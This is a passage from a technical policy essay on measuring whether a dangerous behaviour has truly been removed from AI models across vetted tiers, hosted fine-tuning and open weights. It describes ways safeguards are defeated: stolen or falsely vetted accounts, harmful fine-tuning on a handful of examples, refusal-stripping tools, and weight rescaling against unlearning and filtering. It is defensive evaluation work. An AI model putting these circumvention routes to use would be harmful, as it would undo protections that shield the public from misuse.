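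Their safety case also covers only novices. That made sense for models that could teach an amateur what experts already know, but newer models may help experts too. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Once the prompts-only budget has to include such actors, the time a novice would need is irrelevant, because they could hire people as skilled as the UK institute's experts.

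### One model with two sets of safeguards

Some requests can be dangerous or routine depending on who sends them. A security consultant and a criminal may both ask for help breaking into a company's network, but only the consultant has the company's permission. A classifier given only the text can't reliably distinguish them, so Anthropic set Fable 5 to block such requests from everyone until Anthropic can better limit access to people it can trust.

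A developer can try to solve this problem with vetted tiers, serving one model with strict safeguards to the public and with looser ones to customers it has checked. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same terms.

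Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. The public version of its GPT-6 Astra model refuses advanced cyber requests.

A developer that offers a model in two tiers can remove a behavior for the public and leave it available to vetted customers, even though both tiers use the same weights. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic found that this makes Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Vetted users of Mythos 5 get the full ability without restoring anything. A developer that claims to have removed a behavior should therefore say which tier the claim covers.

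The looser tier also gives attackers another way in. Someone who wants the removed behavior can try to defeat the public safeguards, or can try to get a vetted account by lying on the application, stealing a login or bribing an employee of an approved company. The restoration cost for a person who starts with only a public account is the cheaper of the two:

$$C_{\text{prompts}} = \min\left(C_{\text{jailbreak}},\; C_{\text{vetted account}}\right)$$

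If defeating the public safeguards costs $20,000 but a stolen login costs $2,000, the restoration cost is $2,000, and improving the classifiers won't raise it. Testers should therefore attack the vetting process as hard as they attack the classifiers. They could adapt the separate ban test that Clymer and colleagues describe by having a red team try to get approved under a false identity or take over an approved account.

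The developer has to vet users itself. If it relied on the model to ask users who they were, an attacker could claim to be a consultant with permission. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

Developers can limit the damage from a misused account by lifting only the safeguards that interfere with a customer's work. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned a program for biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. It also said it would keep all conversations with models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

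That monitoring has a gap. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that some vetted security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from storing their data can keep those agreements until a system that monitors data on the customer's own storage is ready. Those customers have looser safeguards than the public, and if someone takes over one of their accounts, Anthropic has no stored conversations to search.

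## Setting the threshold for customers who can fine-tune

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service chooses a base model, the training examples and a few settings, but never receives the weights. After training, the customer can only send prompts to the tuned model, and the provider may still filter the prompts and answers.

Customers have gained more control since these services began. In 2023, OpenAI let customers choose the training examples and the number of passes through them. Google Cloud now also offers reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model tries many answers and learns to prefer those that score well under rules the customer supplies, up to 16 at once. It also lets customers set the thresholds of its safety filters, so a customer may control some of the checks outside the model.

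### How little training weakened refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, paid less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own service. Before and after the training, they gave the model 330 requests of kinds that company policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With 100 examples, it reached 91.8%.

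The $0.20 excludes the time needed to collect ten examples and learn the service, which is probably a few hours. The experiment also measured only whether the model would comply, not whether its answers would help a criminal. Even so, practically any attacker has 20 cents and a few hours to spend, so the harmful behavior these refusals block is only suppressed.

Newer models did no better. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reported that the strongest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers tune could still lose their safeguards with as few as 10 harmful examples. OpenAI accepts any job with at least 10 examples, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires at least 32 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. A provider therefore can't identify dangerous jobs by their size.

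The 2026 tests by Hossain and colleagues cover only open-weight models, so they can't show how much a provider's checks add to the cost.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, concluded in a 2024 policy brief that closed models with a fine-tuning service are "much closer" to open models in risk than policymakers assumed. That was a fair reading of the 2023 result, in which OpenAI's checks stopped nothing. But a provider can improve its checks or delete a tuned model, which a developer can't do after publishing the weights. Because the training is so cheap, nearly all of the restoration cost at this access level has to come from the provider's controls.

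### What each control costs attackers and honest customers

A provider can decline to offer a model for fine-tuning, which leaves an attacker with only prompts and returns the restoration cost to the prompts-only figure. Offering only weaker models also helps, because a model that knows little virology is little use to a bioterrorist even if it never refuses. This control keeps honest customers on old models. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a thread on a Google forum, a customer was running a commercial service on tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down in June 2026, and the customer could find no newer Gemini model that accepted the same kind of training.

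Restricting who may tune a model forces an attacker to build a convincing business, or to buy or steal an approved account. The illustrative budget for this level, $100,000 and six months, assumed an attacker with this kind of cover. Approval also delays honest customers, probably new companies the most because they have no track record. In *Allowlist request*, another forum thread, a company asks Google for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for live interviews, after finding that it could tune only the older 2.5 models.

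Screening the training data makes attackers look for examples that will pass. Microsoft's Azure service, as described in 2025, fails a fine-tuning job if its data contain harmful material above a set severity, and doesn't charge the customer for the failed job. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested three screens on their 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, the screen on OpenAI's fine-tuning service let every example through, and GPT-4 caught all of them. All three missed a second set of ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful, and training on those raised the share of worst-rated answers from 0% to 87.3%.

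OpenAI's screen seems to have become stricter since then. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer reports that the public moderation tool flagged hardly any of a dataset that the fine-tuning service refused. Honest customers also lose some privacy, because the provider has to inspect data that may be confidential. With reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider needs to check the scoring rules and the answers they reward, since the uploaded file may contain only questions.

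Because the provider runs the training, it can also add its own examples. In the 2023 experiments, mixing 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones reduced the share of worst-rated answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. That is a large improvement for very little money, but the share is still far above the original 1.8%. Hossain and colleagues note that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning depend on central control of the process, so developers can't impose them on people who hold the weights. The extra examples might also make a tuned model worse at the customer's task, but the 2023 experiments did not test this.

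The provider can test a fine-tuned model before letting anyone use it. OpenAI tests each one in 13 categories, such as violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. An attacker then needs a model that passes the test but still has the behavior. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that this was possible with a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2% of the ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% under a condition that an ordinary test would not include. OpenAI's list has no separate category for phishing or biological weapons, so a developer that claims to have removed either behavior should test for it specifically.

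These tests sometimes block harmless models. A customer describes one case in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread about a model trained to plan data analysis. The model failed OpenAI's tests even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had issued an update to stop this from happening again. OpenAI also tells customers which categories a model failed. Honest customers need that information to repair their data, but it helps attackers who want to try again.

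Providers keep monitoring a model for as long as they serve it. A provider that detects misuse can close the account, and the attacker then loses both the account and the tuned model. The longer the harmful project takes, the more likely this is to happen before the attacker finishes. Honest customers bear some of that risk too. A reply in *Advanced spelling/grammar check with fine-tuned gpt models* warns a developer who makes writing software that OpenAI can suspend accounts over what their tuned models produce.

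### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and gives the closing dates on its *Deprecations* page. Google and Amazon still offer theirs. Google Cloud lists the models that customers can tune in *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* and *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, and AWS lists its models in *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, explains its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

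| Provider | Models | Published checks and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions | Only recently active customers can start jobs. OpenAI screens the training data and tests the tuned model in 13 categories |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite by reinforcement, and open Gemma 4 models by example answers | Usage policies and adjustable safety filters apply. Evaluation after supervised tuning is optional |
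| Amazon | Its own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku, and Llama 3.1 to 3.3 from Meta | The guide to fine-tuning sets out no safety test for tuned models |
| Thinking Machines Lab | The company's own Inkling models have public weights | The company names monitoring and vetting as options for staged releases, but does not list Tinker's checks |

A provider with no entry in the last column may still run checks, since companies have reasons to keep some of them private. But a customer or regulator can't count an undisclosed check as evidence that a behavior is removed.

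OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that the company found the risk too high.

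Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so the company will have to monitor their outputs long after the last training job. An attacker could also still steal an account with a useful tuned model. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the subject of the 2023 experiment, shut down on October 23, 2026. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with models based on GPT-4.1 mini worries that the money spent training them will be wasted.

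Amazon, by contrast, added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock in December 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains* (2025) gives the company's own figure for the average improvement over untuned models. If that figure is even roughly right, withdrawing fine-tuning would deprive many customers of a large gain in accuracy. However, Amazon's list of tunable models excludes Anthropic's newer and more dangerous ones, and the only Claude model on it is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024.

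Several models in the table, including Llama, Gemma and Inkling, have public weights. If a hosted service turns an attacker away, the attacker can train one of these models elsewhere, so a developer should judge removal in them by the open-weights threshold, even if most customers use the hosted version. Thinking Machines Lab presents hosted fine-tuning as a possible stage before publishing a model's weights. The hosted threshold applies while those weights remain private.

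### Customers who restore a behavior by accident

Some customers weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the share of worst-rated answers to harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Training a model to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse, or the model may lose some of its earlier training.

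Mixing in safety examples helped less with Alpaca than with the harmful data. Adding 250 lowered the share from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. Refusals weakened more consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for requests on other subjects, so a single average could hide a serious loss in one of these.

These results come from a 2023 model that OpenAI is about to retire, and current models may be more resistant. Customers still report the problem, though. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, one customer had run every training prompt through OpenAI's moderation tool, but the tuned model occasionally produced violent or discriminatory text. The customer suspected that the tool had missed some abusive examples, so the report isn't clear evidence that harmless data caused the problem.

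The people most exposed may be the customer's own users. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high school students and trusts that the original safeguards still work. The tutor's users then have prompts-only access to a model that may refuse far less than the one the developer tested. A fraudster using the tutor could get it to write phishing emails without paying for any training.

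### A threshold that covers attackers and accidents

In their 2024 paper on durable safeguards, Qi and colleagues distinguished the risk that an average user removes a safeguard by accident from the risk that an adversary removes it on purpose. Providers that offer fine-tuning need a test for each risk.

The two risks are connected, because an attacker can exploit accidents. Let $p$ be the chance that an ordinary fine-tuning job restores the behavior and the provider still serves the model. Let $c$ be the cost of running one such job and checking the result. Someone who keeps submitting ordinary jobs will need about $1/p$ of them on average, so the expected restoration cost $C$ can't exceed $c/p$. If the behavior passes the budget test, meaning that $C$ is greater than the budget $B$ times the margin $m$, then

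$$mB < C \le \frac{c}{p} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p < \frac{c}{mB}$$

Passing the budget test therefore limits how often accidents can happen, but the limit may be too loose. The table assumes that a job costs $30 to run and check, that honest customers tune 20,000 models a year, and that the developer wants a threefold margin.

| | Phishing emails | Help with a known biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
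| Attacker budget | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Required restoration cost | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Limit on the chance of an accident per job | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Limit on accidental restorations a year | 200 | 2 |

A service could thus withstand the fraudster and still have nearly 200 tuned models in use that write phishing emails for anyone who asks. Banning people who kept submitting jobs would loosen the limit further, because it would raise the attacker's cost without making accidents rarer.

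A behavior should count as removed for hosted fine-tuning only if it satisfies both of these conditions:

$$C > mB \qquad\text{and}\qquad N\,p_{\text{max}} \le A$$

Here $N$ is the number of models that honest customers tune in a year, and $A$ is how many accidental restorations the developer can accept. The bound $p_{\text{max}}$ is the highest value of $p$ consistent with the test results at, say, 95% confidence. If testers run $n$ ordinary jobs and none restores the behavior, $p_{\text{max}}$ is about $3/n$. With 20,000 tuned models a year and a limit of 20 accidental restorations, testers would need about 3,000 jobs without a restoration, which would cost $90,000 at $30 each.

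The test jobs should resemble customers' actual jobs and cover the range of settings customers can choose. In the 2023 experiments, the same harmless data damaged an open model more under some settings than others. If its contracts allow, a provider could instead test a random sample of customers' models more thoroughly than usual.

The accident test also needs a stricter definition of restoration. An attacker may want a usable phishing email in nine attempts out of ten. By that standard, the model trained on Alpaca would not count as restored, even though its users could get harmful answers to 31.8% of their requests just by asking. A better standard for accidents is that the tuned model, with the provider's filters running, should refuse about as often as the original and still meet the prompts-only threshold. Testers should apply this standard separately to each behavior the developer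 claims to have removed.

In the phishing example, restoration through hosted fine-tuning cost $1,500, half of what the developer required. Suppose the provider adds identity checks, and the cheapest method testers can then find costs $4,000. The behavior passes the budget test, though testers may have missed a cheaper method. The testers then run 3,000 ordinary jobs, and 12 of them produce models that fail the stricter standard but still reach customers. At that rate, there would be about 80 accidental restorations a year, four times the limit, so the developer can't yet call the behavior removed. It could mix safety examples into every job and run the 3,000 again. It would also have to repeat the budget test, because the training process that attackers use would have changed.

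This approach is impractical for the worst harms. If the developer could accept only one accidental restoration of help with biological weapons every ten years, $A$ would be 0.1, and testers would need 600,000 fine-tuning jobs without a failure. No provider is likely to run that many. A provider could instead withhold fine-tuning for any model that has the dangerous knowledge, or offer a model whose developer filtered that knowledge out of the pretraining data. Filtering helps because fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts can weaken a model's refusals but is very unlikely to teach it virology.

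## Setting the threshold for holders of open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses nearly all the controls that raised the restoration cost for people with less access. It can no longer check identities, screen training data, ban accounts or quickly patch a jailbreak. It also can't rely on filters because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, nobody can control the inputs and outputs of a model that users run themselves. The restoration cost therefore has to come from the weights alone.

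The attacker also has unlimited time. The developer of a hosted model can patch jailbreaks, but a downloaded file never changes, while chips get cheaper and attack methods improve. Publishing a safer version doesn't remove the copies people already have. Restoration therefore has to cost more than the attacker budget for as long as the behavior would be dangerous, not only on release day. If the restoration cost halves every year, a developer that wants a removal to last three years needs an initial cost eight times what the budget and margin alone would require.

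### One restored copy serves everyone

As noted earlier, people who download a restored copy of a model pay almost nothing for it. For someone who wants a removed behavior, the cost is

$$C_{\text{user}} = \min(C_{\text{restore}},\; P)$$

where $P$ is the price of a restored copy. Until somebody makes one, $P$ is in effect infinite. Once somebody gives a copy away, $P$ is close to zero. A criminal group might sell copies for $500 each instead, but that price would last only until a buyer leaked one.

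Sharing of this kind is already common. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on a freely available tool that strips refusals from open models (the article also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The reporters used the tool on Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's maker told them that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

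Both counts come from the maker, who has an interest in reporting large numbers, and the download count includes repeat downloads by people and automated systems. But even if only one download in 100 represented a separate person, there would be 130,000 users for 3,500 altered models, or about 37 per model. Most people who use a model without refusals have evidently not removed the refusals themselves.

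The open-weights budget should match that of the best-funded group willing to share its work. If an intelligence service spent $10 million restoring a dangerous behavior and kept the result to itself, the harm would be limited to what that service did with it. A group of hobbyists with $50,000 that publishes its work makes the behavior available to everyone. When a developer lists possible attackers, it should estimate how much each could spend and how likely each is to share its work.

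Raising the restoration cost can help even if it stays below the attacker budget, because fewer groups can then afford to restore the behavior. Suppose 20 groups could afford it and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing the result within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If a better safeguard left only three groups able to afford it, the chance would fall to about 27%. The behavior would still not count as removed, but the developer would probably have gained some time.

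The comparisons below use a budget of $1 million, the upper limit of RAND's class for cybercrime syndicates and the lowest figure the forum reader suggested for the open-source community. This is modest for a catastrophic behavior, since the illustrative budget for help with a biological weapon was $5 million. With a threefold margin over the $1 million budget, restoration would have to cost more than $3 million.

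### Refusals and unlearned knowledge

Refusal training adds almost nothing to the restoration cost of an open-weight model. The Financial Times needed ten minutes to undo it, and none of the 21 models in TamperBench withstood every attack. Those models were small, but Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger ones on 64 harmful examples as a preliminary check. Larger models cost more to train, but these two showed no extra resistance. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller relative.

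Special defenses did little better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models, using the settings each defense's developers recommended. On two of the models, four of the defenses left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others gave the Llama models hardly any protection, with average harmfulness still at least 0.70 after attack, and cut their scores on a broad academic exam from around 40% to below 10%. The seventh, TAR, is discussed below.

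*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning also fail without any retraining. A developer that measures only how many training steps it takes to restore a removed behavior can therefore miss the easiest way to restore it.

RMU, a common unlearning method, trains a model so that its internal activity on a dangerous subject becomes meaningless while its activity on other subjects stays the same. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested a model treated with RMU on the WMDP biology questions. It scored 31.2% before any attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After 28 different fine-tuning attacks, its average score was 57.7%, compared with 70.5% for a model with no defense. The average attack thus restored about two-thirds of what unlearning had removed, and a real attacker would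 use the best attack available.

People can also undo this kind of safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which similarly disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject. The protection quickly disappeared when they fine-tuned the treated models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology.

### Training against simulated attacks

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues seemed to show that a developer could build lasting protection into a finished model, using a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They first applied an ordinary safeguard and then trained the model for 750 rounds. In each round, the training program simulated attackers who fine-tuned the model for 64 steps, then adjusted the original weights so that those attackers would have done worse. A second objective kept the model close to its earlier version on harmless text.

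"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who can run 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning but can't use a significant fraction of the computing used in pretraining. Across the paper's 28 attacks, the model defended with TAR scored an average of 31.3% on the biology questions, but the defense lowered its general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.9%. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge removed. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

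Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of the 28 attacks, both of the same kind, defeated their defense, TAR, and they expected future work to fix this easily. Later tests were much less favorable. Qi and colleagues recovered most of the lost knowledge using attacks that TAR was supposed to resist, and found that a corrected version had lost most of its usefulness. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models, it lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons, partly because they considered it delicate and expensive to run.

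*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and notes that there has been little research on safety tools made specifically for open weights. Citing an earlier version of that review, Hossain and colleagues write that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that when other teams attack the same kinds of defense, the best hold out for only several hundred. A developer that has tested its own safeguard should therefore assume that the true figure is at least ten times lower until an outside team has tried to break the safeguard.

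### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues built the filters for *Deep Ignorance* from a list of technical terms taken from about 24,000 documents on potentially dangerous biology. They flagged any pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. The weaker filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. This cut the share of documents removed in that stage from about 9% to 5%.

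The complete filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. At the rental price used earlier, $2.30 per chip per hour, that comes to about $6,600. The researchers found no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

They also had to make sure that the exam measured knowledge. On the standard WMDP biology questions, always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, nearly double the rate expected from guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

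The filtered models withstood the 10,000-step attack, which trained them twice on the same 24,000 biology documents, for a total of 305 million tokens. They also passed the accident test that circuit breaking had failed, because fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not change their knowledge of dangerous biology.

The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, that is about $100, which is more than the rule of thumb's $20 but still trivial. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

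They expect training text to be the attacker's main expense. Making the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000, though that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. From this they infer that good training text for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need substantial expert help. Dangerous text may be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless substitute they used. They also say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on a dataset relates to how well it restores a model's knowledge.

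O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions to test how well filtered models use facts supplied in the prompt. An expert could answer each question from memory, and anyone could answer it after reading a particular abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

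The researchers argue that a model which has to look facts up gives an attacker limited help, since the attacker could look them up directly. This is true of a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for a model that can read 200 papers, find where they conflict and explain the result to a beginner. The small models in this study could not do that, but larger ones can do much more of it, so filtering may protect less as models get better at using what they read.

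Filtering also suits only some behaviors. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, the resulting models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Phishing probably belongs with the tendencies, because a model that can write a polite email from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and no filter could remove that ability and leave ordinary email writing intact.

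Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different objection in The Irish Times article, warning that a model trained without dangerous material might be too naive to notice malicious use. This matters to an honest company that runs the model with its safeguards on and wants it to recognize suspicious requests. It matters much less against a hostile user who can strip out refusals in ten minutes, because noticing misuse would no longer lead the model to refuse.

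### Whether filtering itself slows restoration

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result with the rescaling experiment mentioned earlier. They took the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one, and rescaled some of the weights in a way that left each model's outputs unchanged. They then trained both on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 questions they had held back. These are the averages of three runs:

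| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap on the held-out questions. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model look resistant. It typically needed 225 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, up from 125, while the filtered model needed 150. An evaluator who knew only these learning speeds might have mistaken the unfiltered model for the filtered one.

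Rosati and colleagues say at one point that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is just an artifact of how the weights represent the model. The evidence better supports their more cautious conclusion that filtering may still slow an attack in practice.

The comparison is uneven because only the filtered model was rescaled. It then learned faster and caught up with the original unfiltered model. An attacker could presumably try rescaling the unfiltered model too, but the paper does not report that test. If the unfiltered model also learned faster after rescaling, filtering might still give an advantage.

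Another problem is that the two studies used the exam differently. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific documents and tested on questions chosen to defeat guesswork. Rosati and colleagues trained on exam questions drawn from the full set of 1,273, where picking the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered model's score of 45.3% is about what that strategy would achieve. Some of the rise to 54.0% may therefore reflect skill at the exam rather than knowledge of biology, though the same could be true of the unfiltered model's score.

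The scores are also imprecise. With 100 held-out questions, a score near 55% has a standard error of about five points from the choice of questions alone. The remaining six-point gap between the rescaled filtered model and the unfiltered one could therefore be due to chance, as could part of the improvement.

However, whether the filtered model fully caught up matters little for restoration cost, because the rescaling needed no extra data or training and the model then learned more in the same number of steps. An evaluator who doesn't try this kind of preparation will probably overestimate resistance. The 10,000-step test should be repeated with rescaled weights, on scientific text, before a developer relies on its result.

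### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering withholds material on a subject but doesn't train a model to avoid it, and the model can still learn a good deal about the subject from what remains. *DETER* tests whether a developer can do better by also using some of the removed documents as negative examples.

Glarou and Jaggi, who developed the method, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They ranked the documents in a pretraining collection by medical content and removed the top ones until they had cut 20% of the tokens. They then pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step on highly medical text that made the model worse at predicting such text. The ordinary steps repaired most of the damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

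To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. They tuned the attack separately for each model and used the fastest version.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and unlearning | Filtering and *DETER* | *DETER* as a multiple of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 |
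| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

Unlearning with RMU increased the cost of undoing filtering by less than half at every model size. *DETER* increased it far more, and its advantage grew with model size. The side effects were limited. The largest model retained slightly less biology knowledge than with filtering alone, which is unsurprising because biology is so close to medicine, and its loss on general text barely changed.

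The multiple of 20 applies to a tiny amount. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a model of 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on one H100 and costs two cents. Undoing filtering alone costs about a tenth of a cent. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small in absolute terms and that every method they tested failed within them.

Larger models would cost more to restore, but probably not enough. If a model 100 times larger needed 100 times as many tokens, which is a generous assumption, restoring it would cost 10,000 times as much, or about $200 of computing. The experiments stop at about one billion weights, with one pretraining run for each model, so even the direction of the trend at larger sizes is a guess.

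The multiple matters more if text is scarce. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues used average roughly 6,000 tokens. At that length, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 documents and 2.09 million is about 335. Medical papers are free and plentiful, so the difference did not hinder the simulated attacker. For a subject on which each useful document takes an expert days to find or write, needing 335 instead of 16 could be a serious obstacle. An attacker could reuse documents, which would shrink the difference by an unknown amount.

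The two studies' results for filtering differ too much to compare directly. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted 305 million tokens, while the filtered model in *DETER* resisted only 0.10 million, about 3,000 times fewer. The subjects, model sizes and attacks all differ, but the definition of restoration probably explains much of the gap. A model can quickly learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning the facts tested on an exam. On medical exams, the *DETER* models were still worse than the filtered ones at the end of the attack, well after they had matched the unfiltered model at predicting papers. A developer should use the definition closer to what an attacker needs, which is usually correct answers.

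### Measured costs beside a $1 million budget

The computing costs below use the earlier assumptions about chip speed and rental prices, and they exclude labor and text. The table does not rank the safeguards, because the models and definitions of restoration differ.

| Safeguard | What testers found | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The Irish Times article reports removal from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes | Close to zero |
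| Unlearning | In *DETER*, 0.15 million tokens undid unlearning and filtering together in a model with about one billion weights | Less than a cent |
| TAR | Qi and colleagues recovered exam scores above 60% with attacks of the kinds it claimed to resist | Less than $10, even for 5,000 steps |
| Data filtering | O'Brien and colleagues failed to undo it with 305 million tokens of biology text. Rosati and colleagues partly undid it in 293 steps on exam questions | More than about $100 for the first attack, less than $1 for the second |
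| Filtering with suppression | In *DETER*, 2.09 million tokens undid it in a model with about one billion weights | About two cents |

Each of these figures is less than $1,000, far below $1 million or $3 million. Only the entry for the first attack on data filtering could greatly understate the cost of restoring the behavior, because that attack failed and the table records only the cost of the attempt.

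Even so, the filtered model could not have passed. Pretraining an unfiltered model of the same size from scratch would cost roughly $36,000, as calculated earlier, and would require only ordinary public text. An attacker with $1 million could do that 27 times. Because the attacker could build an unprotected version instead, no safeguard on a model this small can count as removal against that budget.

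The same calculation shows how large a model must be for the test to be meaningful. Pretraining cost rises with the square of model size if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model. At the ratio of text to weights that O'Brien and colleagues used, pretraining would cost more than $3 million only for models above about 63 billion weights. Below that size, a developer planning for a $1 million attacker can skip the search for a durable safeguard and instead assess what an attacker could do with the model.

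For a larger model, the cost of text and labor becomes important. Fine-tuning a filtered model with 70 billion weights on 305 million tokens would take about ten times as much computing as before and cost roughly $1,000. If the attacker also had to spend $200,000 on text, as much as the whole WMDP project cost, and $9,000 on staff, the total would be $210,000, or 7% of the required $3 million. The developer could claim that a professional criminal with $10,000 could not afford to restore the behavior, but that claim would hold only until someone with more money shared a restored copy.

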